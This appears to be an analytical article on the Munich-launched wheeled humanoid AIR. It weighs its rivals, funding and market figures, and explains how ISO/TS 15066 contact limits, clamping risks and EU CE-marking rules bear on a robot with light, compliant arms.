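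Agile Robots is based in Munich, where Embodied AI held its launch. Its humanoid, Agile ONE, moves between workstations by itself and has cameras, laser distance sensors and speech recognition, according to Agile Robots' *The next evolution in Physical AI*. Robotics and Automation News (2025) describes three layers of software, for task planning, quick reactions and fine movements. Agile Robots says it trained the software on one of Europe's largest sets of real industrial data, together with simulated data and data that people collected. It planned to start full production in early 2026. These descriptions of the robot's abilities come from its maker and don't show how often it succeeds at a named plant.

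The Paris company UMA, short for Universal Mechanical Assistant, is at an earlier stage with its humanoid Northstar. Hacklabs' *UMA emerges from stealth with Northstar, a Paris-built humanoid for European industry* reports that UMA planned to deliver a wheeled proof of concept first and a version with legs later, and was aiming for its first pilots in 2026. According to The Star's *Ex-Tesla scientist unveils plans for European humanoid robot* (2026), UMA's founder, Remi Cadene, gave a reporter a demonstration in July in which robot arms picked up plastic wall plugs and sorted them by colour. This is a reasonable test of vision and grasping, but it doesn't involve pushing parts into tight holes.

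Cadene previously led robotics at Hugging Face, the company behind LeRobot, one of the libraries Embodied AI wanted its new engineer to integrate. Embodied AI may therefore be using software that a competitor's founder helped develop. This is common in robot learning, where much of the code is open, so neither company can rely on the basic learning method to stay ahead.

The table also includes Xiaomi's humanoids, which fit nuts in the company's own car plant.

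| Robot | Work | Published result | Who stands behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | trials at unnamed manufacturers | none for AIR | – |
| HMND 01 | moving boxes at Siemens | 60 an hour, above 90% success | maker and customer |
| Xiaomi's humanoids | fitting self-tapping nuts | 98% success | Xiaomi, as both maker and customer |
| Agile ONE | manufacturing and logistics | descriptions of abilities | maker |
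| Northstar | planned industrial pilots | arms sorted wall plugs in a laboratory | maker, in front of a reporter |

These percentages don't show which robot is better, because the tasks, speeds and definitions of success differ. A robot that fits nuts 98% of the time isn't necessarily better than one that moves boxes 90% of the time. To compare two robots properly, a manufacturer would have to test both on the same cables at the same bench.

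### Does a factory robot need a human body?

Some of AIR's competitors doubt that factories need humanoids at all. Mimic, a Zurich company, makes robot hands and the AI to control them. It mounts the hands on standard robot arms rather than humanoid bodies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mimic raises $16M to build AI models for human-like robotic hands* (2025). Stephan-Daniel Gravert, a co-founder, told the publication that "there aren't many industrial scenarios where the full-body form factor truly adds value".

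This argument is strong for work at a single bench, where a robot needs hands, arms and cameras but not legs. Standard arms are also a mature product. Many can return to a position within a tenth of a millimetre, and a plant's technicians may already know how to repair them. A company that buys its arms can spend its money on the hands and software, which are the harder parts of handling a cable. However, Gravert has a commercial interest in this view.

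The main argument for a mobile robot is that a fixed arm is often idle. Suppose three workstations each need a robot for two hours in an eight-hour shift. Three fixed arms would each be idle for 75% of the shift. One mobile robot could do all six hours of work, plus six station changes of five minutes each, in six and a half hours. The factory could then pay up to three times the price of a fixed arm for the mobile robot without spending more than it would on three arms.

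But on an assembly line, a new product reaches each of the three stations about every minute, so all three usually need the robot at the same time. One robot can't replace three arms there, no matter how fast it drives. So mobility most helps manufacturers that make small batches, or that often rearrange their lines and don't want to bolt down a new cell each time.

A manufacturer can also get two mobile arms without a humanoid by putting two standard arms on a wheeled cart. AIR's advantage over such a cart would have to come from its light, compliant arms, but Embodied AI has to develop, build and repair those arms, which nobody else makes.

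Besides climbing stairs, a two-legged robot can stand in a narrower space than a wheeled one. This could help in a cramped plant designed for people, but on an ordinary factory floor it probably doesn't outweigh the drawbacks of legs.

By choosing wheels, Embodied AI has in effect agreed with Gravert about legs, but it has disagreed about arms. Accounts of UMA's plans differ. The Next Web's *Ex-Tesla Optimus scientist launches UMA to build Europe’s humanoid robot* describes a mobile two-armed robot for warehouses and assembly lines and a separate, more compact humanoid for hospitals, laboratories and homes. Under that plan, the humanoid would work where people's surroundings are hardest to change, and a robot like AIR would work in the factory. But according to Hacklabs, UMA is developing a legged humanoid for industry too, with wheels only as a first step.

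The evidence from Embodied AI's customers slightly favours Gravert. The company's only known installation in regular production is the stationary two-arm cell. That customer may have chosen the cell because AIR didn't exist yet, so its next order would be more informative. If customers who could have either product keep choosing the cell, AIR's wheels and torso are probably not worth their price.

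### How many humanoids companies ship

Published counts of humanoid robots conflict. A report at the World Robot Conference put China's shipments above 40,000 in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint, a market research firm, reportedly counted about 38,000 worldwide over three quarters.

If Counterpoint's figure covers the first three quarters of 2026, the two figures can't both be right under the same definition, because China alone would have shipped more robots in six months than the whole world did in nine. Spread evenly, 38,000 robots in nine months would be about 25,000 in six, and the Chinese figure is at least 58% higher than that. The gap is larger if shipments grew during the year, because less of Counterpoint's total would then fall in the first half.

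The two counts most likely differ because they include different machines. One may include robots with a human-like torso on wheels, while the other requires legs. AIR would appear only in the first. Whether a count includes small humanoids for schools and entertainment could also make a big difference, because they are cheap and sell in large numbers. Or the counts may define a shipment differently. For example, only one may include robots that makers send to their own training centres, which have left the factory but have not been sold.

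Either way, humanoids are still a small part of industrial automation. At the higher Chinese rate, makers in China would ship about 80,000 humanoids a year, equal to about 13% of the industrial robots that factories install annually. Many of those humanoids would go to laboratories, schools and shows instead of production lines.

Humanoid claims 34,000 pre-orders, nearly as many robots as Counterpoint counted from all makers in three quarters. Delivering even half of them would make the company one of the largest suppliers in the world, so the figure is not a reliable forecast of sales.

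For Embodied AI, the volume matters mainly because it lowers competitors' costs. In many industries, the cost of making a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. If the drop is 15%, then:

cost of the *n*th robot = cost of the first × 0.85^(log₂ *n*)

The 100th robot would cost 34% as much as the first, and the 10,000th about 12%. A maker that has built 10,000 robots could therefore produce one for about a third of what it costs a maker that has built 100. The 15% is only an illustration, and the difference would be smaller in practice because both makers can buy cameras, batteries and computers from suppliers that produce them in bulk. This doesn't apply to AIR's tendon-driven arms, whose cost will depend much more on how many robots Embodied AI itself sells.

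### What Embodied AI has raised

Embodied AI has more money than the start-up databases suggest, though still very little for this industry. Its *Robotics engineer internship*, a job advert that was online in March 2026, puts the company's non-dilutive funding (money such as grants and prizes, for which the founders give up no shares) at more than CHF 1 million. The advert was probably written somewhat earlier, since it encourages people to apply before 1 March.

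FounderNest lists only about $398,000 in funding. That equals the $233,000 grant of January 2026 plus the CHF 150,000 from Venture Kick, which was worth about $165,000 in February 2025, so the database seems to have counted only those two awards. Tech.eu's *Helix Robotics* lists another grant of €106,000, or about CHF 100,000 at the time, from the Foundation for Technological Innovation on 4 February 2025. The three awards total well under CHF 500,000, so more than half of the company's own figure has no public source. Research grants could account for the rest.

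The internship advert also announces an "ambitious" pre-seed round, usually a start-up's first sale of shares to professional investors. Look AI Ventures is now an investor, so a sale of this kind has probably taken place. ICTjournal's article does not give the amount or name any other investors.

Look AI Ventures can't have provided a very large sum alone. *Look AI Ventures*, a page in an anonymous investor directory, describes a Prague fund that started in late 2022 and aims to raise €20 million for young AI companies. It invests up to €250,000 at first and can add up to €1 million later. According to the page, the fund looked at more than 6,000 start-ups in 2024 and invested in four. It probably only glanced at most of them, so the low selection rate isn't much of an endorsement of AIR's engineering.

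The sums in the table below cover different things, and some are totals while others are single rounds.

| Company | Money | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied AI | over CHF 1 million | non-dilutive funding by early 2026 |
| mimic | over $20 million | total by November 2025 |
| UMA | about $40 million | amount reportedly sought, not confirmed |
| Humanoid | $152 million | Series A round, July 2026 |
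| Agile Robots | $500 million | one round, November 2026 |
| Apptronik | $935 million | one round, 2026 |

Humanoid's funding round valued the company at $1.35 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026). The Innovator reports that the American company Apptronik, whose backers include Google and Mercedes-Benz, reached a valuation of $5.5 billion, and that Agility Robotics expects to raise more than $620 million by merging with a listed shell company.

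Agile Robots' round is around 400 times as large as the grants Embodied AI has reported. If Look AI Ventures had already invested €1 million, the round would still be around 200 times as large as the grants and that investment combined. A bigger pre-seed round would narrow the gap, but Agile Robots' round would still be far larger.

### What a small company can do with that

If an engineer costs a Swiss company CHF 130,000 a year, including insurance and a desk, CHF 1 million pays for just under eight years of one engineer's work. It would pay a team of ten for about nine months, with nothing left for parts. Agile Robots' $500 million would pay for roughly 3,000 years of one engineer's work. FounderNest lists Embodied AI as having one to ten employees. That figure may be out of date, but the company clearly can't try ten designs at once and keep the best.

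A small team can still build a good robot for a few customers. It can get its learning software from open libraries, as Embodied AI does, and start from policies trained by richer laboratories. Paid trials bring in some revenue and show the company which tasks are worth solving. A customer with one awkward cable job mostly cares whether the robot can do that job, so Embodied AI doesn't need a robot that works everywhere. A ten-person company may also give that job more attention than a large company would.

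Training data is harder to get cheaply. Xu (2026) reports in *‘Space race of our time’* that European executives at the Machina Summit in Paris called getting this data a major obstacle and urged policymakers to act. If an operator costs CHF 50 an hour and spends half the time putting parts back, 1,000 hours of recordings cost CHF 100,000. At that rate, all of Embodied AI's reported grants would pay for about 10,000 hours. A competitor with $500 million could buy about 100,000 hours for 2 or 3% of its money.

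Embodied AI's way around this is to collect the recordings at customers' plants, where the robot is supposed to be useful anyway. That is a good plan if the customers pay for the operators and let the company reuse the data. But the company's supply of data then depends on its sales, and a competitor with thousands of robots at work would collect far more the same way.

Endurance tests are expensive too. To learn how long the tendons last, engineers have to run several arms until they fail, because a single arm may be unusually good or bad. If an arm and its motors cost CHF 20,000, wearing out 20 of them would cost CHF 400,000. Embodied AI could save money by testing single joints, or by replacing only the cables between runs, but it would learn less about how a complete arm ages.

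A factory also has to consider what happens if its supplier runs out of money. It can usually find a replacement for a standard arm, but only Embodied AI makes AIR's. A careful buyer might buy spare tendons in advance or ask the company to deposit its drawings and software with a third party. In June 2026 the company still wanted at least one team member with two or more years at a firm that runs robots or other devices in the field. The gap is modest and fixable, but a plant manager would look for exactly that kind of experience.

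Embodied AI may run short of staff before it runs short of money. If each new task takes one engineer a month, three engineers can introduce at most 36 tasks a year. To add tasks faster, Agile Robots can hire more engineers, but Embodied AI would need each task to take less time than the one before. It therefore depends more than its richer competitors on skills carrying over from one robot to the next.

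## Working without a cage and the CE marking planned for 2027

Embodied AI calls AIR "physically safe" in the headline of its press release. The claim rests mainly on the robot's light, compliant arms. According to Netzwoche, the company says ISO/TS 15066:2016, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, guided the design.

"Physically safe" is so far only Embodied AI's own description of AIR, and it refers to how the engineers worked. Certification would mean that an outside body had examined the robot and found that it met specific requirements. Neither Netzwoche nor ICTjournal mentions a certificate or a measured contact force, which isn't surprising for a robot still months away from its CE marking.

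### What the specification contains

ISO/TS 15066 supplements ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. It covers four ways for people and robots to work together. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists them as hand guiding, a safety-related stop, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. Embodied AI's argument for AIR depends on power and force limiting, which allows the robot to bump into someone as long as the force and pressure stay below set limits.

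The limits come largely from an experiment at the University of Mainz, where researchers measured when slow, sustained pressure began to hurt in 29 body regions of 100 healthy adults (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification doubles the limits, except for the skull, forehead and face. A robot that stays within these limits should therefore cause little pain and be even less likely to injure anyone.

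ISO revised the second part of ISO 10218 in 2025 and moved the specification's methods for contact limits into an annex without changing them, so the figures that guided AIR's design are still current. But under the revised standard, a robot by itself no longer counts as collaborative. The term now applies only to an application, which means the robot together with its gripper, the part it handles and the place where it works. Zanella and colleagues explain that people had come to believe cobots were safe by design and were neglecting other precautions. A headline about a "physically safe humanoid robot" encourages the same belief.

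### How fast a light arm may move

The specification uses a simple model to convert each force limit into a speed limit. In this model, a robot of mass *m*R moves at speed *v* towards a body part of mass *m*H at rest. A spring of stiffness *k* between them represents the person's flesh.

On contact, the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force is greatest when both move at the same speed, because the spring then stops compressing. Momentum is conserved, so this shared speed is *m*R*v*/(*m*R + *m*H). Subtracting the kinetic energy that remains at that moment from the robot's original kinetic energy gives the energy in the spring:

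energy in the spring = ½*μv*², where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*H + 1/*m*R

A spring that pushes back with a force *F* holds an energy of *F*²/(2*k*). Setting the two equal, with *F* as the highest permitted force, gives the speed limit:

*v* = *F*/√(*μk*)

For *m*R, the specification uses half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the payload.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a force limit of 140 N for the human chest, or 280 N for a brief bump. At 280 N, the chest compresses by 11 mm and absorbs about 1.6 joules, roughly the energy of a 160 g apple dropped one metre.

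The table below compares an arm of AIR's weight with a 20 kg arm. The third column uses the limit for brief contact. The last column uses the 140 N limit and assumes the person's back is against a wall, so the chest can't move away. The 1.2 kg load stands for a 1 kg gripper holding a 200 g plug and cable.

| Arm and load | *m*R | Limit, chest free to move | Limit, chest trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
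| 2 kg arm, empty | 1 kg | 1.8 m/s | 0.89 m/s |
| 20 kg arm, empty | 10 kg | 0.6 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| 2 kg arm, 1.2 kg load | 2.2 kg | 1.2 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| 20 kg arm, 1.2 kg load | 11.2 kg | 0.6 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| 2 kg arm, 5 kg load | 6 kg | 0.8 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| 20 kg arm, 5 kg load | 15 kg | 0.5 m/s | 0.23 m/s |

When both arms are empty, the light arm may move almost three times as fast as the heavy one. With a 5 kg load, it may move only about 45% faster, because the load makes up most of the mass that hits the person. AIR's design therefore helps least at full payload. When handling cables, the light arm can still move about twice as fast, which is an advantage in the work Embodied AI has tested most publicly.

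### What the formula leaves out

The chest can tolerate faster impacts than the face. Using the specification's mass rule, Zanella and colleagues calculated a face limit of 0.15 m/s for the Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm with an *m*R of about 5.5 kg when empty. By the same formula, an empty 2 kg arm could not exceed about 0.36 m/s at the face, whatever the mass of the head. A robot that can't detect which part of the body it might hit has to observe the face limit, unless its workplace keeps faces out of reach.

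The mass rule is also crude. *m*R should represent the mass the person feels at the point of contact, which depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, call the rule simplified and inaccurate. For a sideways blow from a straight arm, the rule is probably about right. The tip of a uniform 2 kg rod, 0.6 m long and swinging from the shoulder, hits like a 0.67 kg mass. A small motor behind a 100:1 gear could add about 0.3 kg, bringing the total close to the 1 kg in the table.

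But the rule gives far too small a mass, and so permits too high a speed, when AIR drives forward with one arm stretched out straight. The arm can't easily fold when its hand hits someone, which puts much of the mass of the torso and base behind the impact.

Engineers disagree about how cautious the formula is in other respects. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the speed limit severely conservative, partly because the specification assumes that the robot and the person don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues reply that bouncing is irrelevant because it happens after the force has peaked. Their reply seems right, since the derivation above uses only the time up to the peak. A better reason to call the limit conservative is that the mass rule overestimates the mass in most poses.

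The formula also doesn't account for AIR's compliance, because the only spring it includes is the person's flesh. If the arm's joints give way, they partly shield the person from the motors and torso, but the arm's own 2 kg still hits at full speed. A soft cover on the arm would help more. In the same model, a cover as stiff as the chest would halve the combined stiffness and allow the arm to move about 40% faster.

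The best argument for making the arms light is that software can do very little about the initial impact. With an empty 2 kg arm, the force on the chest peaks about 10 milliseconds after contact, while a camera that takes 30 pictures a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds. By the time a controller has detected the collision and reversed the motors, the force has usually passed its peak.

### Hands between the gripper and the bench

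At a workbench, a robot is more likely to trap a hand than to hit a chest. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the cobot maker Universal Robots compares brief contact to a bump and lasting contact to clamping, which can significantly damage a trapped hand.

A free hand gets knocked aside, which absorbs much of the blow, but the flesh of a trapped hand has to absorb all of the robot's energy. In the Panda calculation, the speed limit for hands and fingers falls from an average of 2.2 m/s to about 0.3 m/s when the engineers assume clamping and use the simple mass rule. By the same method, the limit would be about 0.5 m/s for an arm with AIR's 2.2 kg from the cable example. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification may underestimate this danger, because it lowers the permitted force for clamping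 but still uses a calculation in which the body part can recoil.

There is also some doubt about which of two force limits, one twice the other, applies when a robot traps a finger but lets go within a tenth of a second. The contact is constrained like a clamp but short like a bump, and Kirschner and colleagues say it fits neither definition.

AIR's limited strength reduces the danger if an arm keeps pressing on someone after the first impact. An arm that can just hold 5 kg at full reach can push with about 50 N there, and with about 100 N at half that reach. Both are below the 140 N limit that *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives for lasting force on the back of the hand. A trapped person still has to get free, however, and if AIR has brakes that stop its arms from dropping when the power fails, those brakes could also hold the hand in place.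 The robot therefore needs a way to release the arm, and the bench needs a layout with few places where a hand can get caught.

Engineers also have to measure the forces, since the real arm may differ from the model. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (peak pressure)* (2021) sets out a procedure for measuring the force and pressure of clamping and comparing them with the limits. Sirris, a Belgian technology centre, reported that ISO/TS 15066 gives limits and calculations but no specific guidance on testing, and that ISO was preparing a separate document on test methods. Such measurements would be the most direct evidence that the robot is "physically safe", and Embodied AI could make them on a single arm before it finishes the rest of the robot.

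### Sharp parts and falling loads

Even a light arm can injure someone if it is holding something sharp. Under DGUV's guidance, the limits on contact apply to the tool and the workpiece as well as the arm. DGUV (2019) explains that pressure sets the limit for small contact areas, so the permitted force falls in proportion to the area, and the permitted speed falls with it. If AIR holds a metal terminal that reduces the contact area to a tenth, it has to move at a tenth of the speed.

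Nelson Shea asks whether an application is acceptable if a harmless robot handles a knife. The answer depends on what the robot does with the knife. A gripper that covers the blade, or a path that keeps the point away from people, would help much more than a lighter arm. The collision formula is irrelevant for a hot part, because even a gentle touch can burn. The factory would need a shield or enough distance between the part and people.

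Falling loads are another problem that light arms don't solve. A 5 kg part that falls one metre hits with 49 joules of energy, about 30 times the amount permitted in the chest example. AIR's tendons add to the risk, since a snapped cable could drop the arm and its load. A gripper that stays closed without power would prevent some accidents, and a brake on the joint or a second cable would prevent others. A brake on the motor in the torso wouldn't help if the cable between the motor and the arm had snapped.

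### The heavy base

AIR's light arms don't protect a person in the robot's path when it drives. The motors in the torso still add to its total weight, and the driving base presumably carries the battery as well.

AIR's total mass isn't public, so this estimate assumes 100 kg. A standing person can't pull back a leg quickly, so the specification uses the whole body's mass, 75 kg, for the lower leg. Scaling the Panda's lower-leg speed limit to AIR's assumed mass gives about 0.16 m/s, far below walking pace. To drive at a useful speed, the base therefore has to detect people and stop before touching them.

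The rules for the base are also separate from those for the arms. ISO has one working group for contact data, another for industrial mobile robots and a third for mobile robots that must actively balance. The third group's work matters most for legged robots. The Robot Report argues that companies can't safely deploy humanoids among people until the new standards are finished, and expects no large deployments before 2027. AIR has wheels, so it may avoid much of this wait if it is stable without active balancing.

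### Detecting people instead

Other companies rely mainly on sensing and software for safety. NVIDIA sells Halos, a system of computers and software that was first used in self-driving cars. Agility is building it into the system that detects people around its humanoid robot, Digit. For Digit to stop in time, its sensors have to detect a person before contact, even in poor light or when the person is behind an obstacle.

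NVIDIA's design has several precautions against AI mistakes. A separate part of the chip, with its own power supply and clock, makes the safety decisions, so a crash in the main program shouldn't stop that part. In an optional version with cameras around the building, another program checks whether the images are good enough, for instance after a lamp has failed or steam has covered a lens. If they aren't, the robot goes back to the stricter safety functions of its onboard sensors.

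NVIDIA's example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Its sensors often misidentify the trailer's walls as obstacles, so the forklift moves very slowly. When the building's cameras show that nobody is in the loading area, the system temporarily switches off the forklift's onboard safety functions, and it switches them on again as soon as somebody enters. This makes the forklift faster, but people's safety depends on the cameras detecting everyone.

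Detection also needs space. Suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s towards a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. If the system takes 0.3 seconds to react and the robot takes another 0.5 seconds to brake, the two come about 1.8 m closer before the robot stops. That is feasible in a warehouse aisle, but a robot working beside a person at a bench would stand still for most of the shift. AIR's light arms suit the bench, a detection system like Digit's suits the aisle, and a robot that drives between benches needs both.

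A fast arm that could cause harm at full speed can also work without a fence if its sensors are good enough. Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* describes the MR-1, an arm that can carry 5 kg, the same as each of AIR's arms, and move at up to 10 m/s. It slows down when it detects something moving nearby. The MR-1 is certified to ISO 10218-1 and already carries the CE marking, though it is a fixed arm, which makes working without a fence easier.

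Generative Bionics, another humanoid maker, covers its robot with touch sensors. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), its chief executive, Daniele Pucci, distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case. The difference matters for AIR too, because a success rate of 95% or 98% is an average and doesn't show what the robot does in the remaining attempts. Touch sensors over the whole arm could help AIR release a person's trapped hand sooner, but they would not prevent the first impact.

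### From risk assessment to CE marking

Humanoid robots generally count as machinery in EU law, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz, so their makers have to assess whether the robots conform to the law and attach the CE marking. A new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, as IBF Solutions explains in *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. AIR's CE marking, planned for 2027, will fall under the new regulation unless Embodied AI sells its first robot in the EU before 20 January.

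The core of the process is a risk assessment. The company has to list the hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and reduce the risks, first by changing the design, then by adding protective devices and finally by warning users about any that remain. It also has to compile technical documentation and sign a declaration that the robot conforms to the law. The collision formula would cover only part of the risk assessment, and the company has to assess the base, the brakes, the electrical system and the emergency stop separately.

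A harmonised standard is one that the EU has officially recognised for a law. It makes CE marking easier because authorities presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A maker can normally show by other means that a machine is safe, so The Robot Report's *Are suppliers ready for new robot safety standards?* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it describes ISO 10218:2025 as becoming mandatory for robots with the CE marking. But for a company with as few people as Embodied AI, following the standard is much less work than devising its own proof.

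Fewer standards cover AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says companies must carry out their risk assessments using current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and should consider the latest scientific knowledge to avoid liability.

### When an outside body has to look at the AI

Makers of most machines can carry out the whole conformity assessment themselves. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions, whose assessment must involve a notified body (an independent organisation authorised by a government). The list includes systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour evolves fully or partly by itself. If such a system is built into a machine, the notified body examines only that system.

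A camera program that has learned to recognise people and stops the robot when they come close performs a safety function. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives human detection by a vision system as an example of AI that affects safety. It is less clear whether a program that stops learning before it leaves the factory still has evolving behaviour. A cautious maker would assume it does, or ask a notified body early.

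AIR's policy, by contrast, only moves the arms to do a task. If the light arms, a conventional speed limiter and ordinary laser scanners on the base keep people safe whatever the policy does, no learned program performs a safety function. Embodied AI could then probably avoid the outside examination of its AI. This would be a large benefit of the mechanical design, because a small company would save money and wouldn't have to prove how a neural network behaves in every situation.

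The light arms aren't enough for this by themselves. Something other than the policy must also keep the hand below 1.8 m/s when it is empty and below 0.8 m/s when it carries 5 kg. A simple solution is to set one low speed limit for all loads, though this would slow the work. If Embodied AI instead used learned vision to let AIR speed up when nobody is near, that vision would perform a safety function and the exception would apply again.

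The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended these rules in July 2026, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Under its introduction, AI meant only for purposes such as automation or convenience does not count as performing a safety function. That helps Embodied AI, whose policy automates a task. But a policy that might swing a heavy part into someone's head could still count as a safety component because its failure endangers people, unless other safeguards make that error harmless. So the company needs those safeguards for legal reasons as well as for safety.

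The same law removes most of the overlap between the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP expects that a manufacturer will generally need one conformity assessment instead of two. The amendments do not change the list of machines that need a notified body.

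If Embodied AI keeps to its schedule, AIR could therefore get its CE marking before the new AI requirements exist. Robots sold after August 2028 may have to meet them, depending on the details and any transitional rules. If Embodied AI designs AIR only for the 2027 rules, it could have to redo part of the work about a year later.

Other laws also apply to AIR. The law firm CMS notes in *Physical AI* that a single robot can now fall under rules on cybersecurity, data and liability at the same time. AIR raises both cybersecurity and data concerns, because anyone who broke into its teleoperation link could move the arms, and its cameras may record the workers at the next bench.

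### A new task needs a new check

The robot's CE marking won't establish whether a particular workstation is safe. Only an application can be collaborative, not the robot itself, so somebody has to assess each combination of gripper, part and bench. A robot that has been plugging in soft cables may need a new assessment before it handles sheet metal, even though its arms haven't changed.

This affects Embodied AI's promise that AIR can usually take over a new task within a month. The month has to include the risk assessment and, where people can touch the robot, measurements of the contact forces. An engineer might do this in a few days if the new task involves a similar cable and the same gripper. It would take longer if the part were sharp or there were a new place where hands could get caught. Retraining the policy for the same task should need less checking, provided that the speed limits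 and other safeguards don't depend on the policy.
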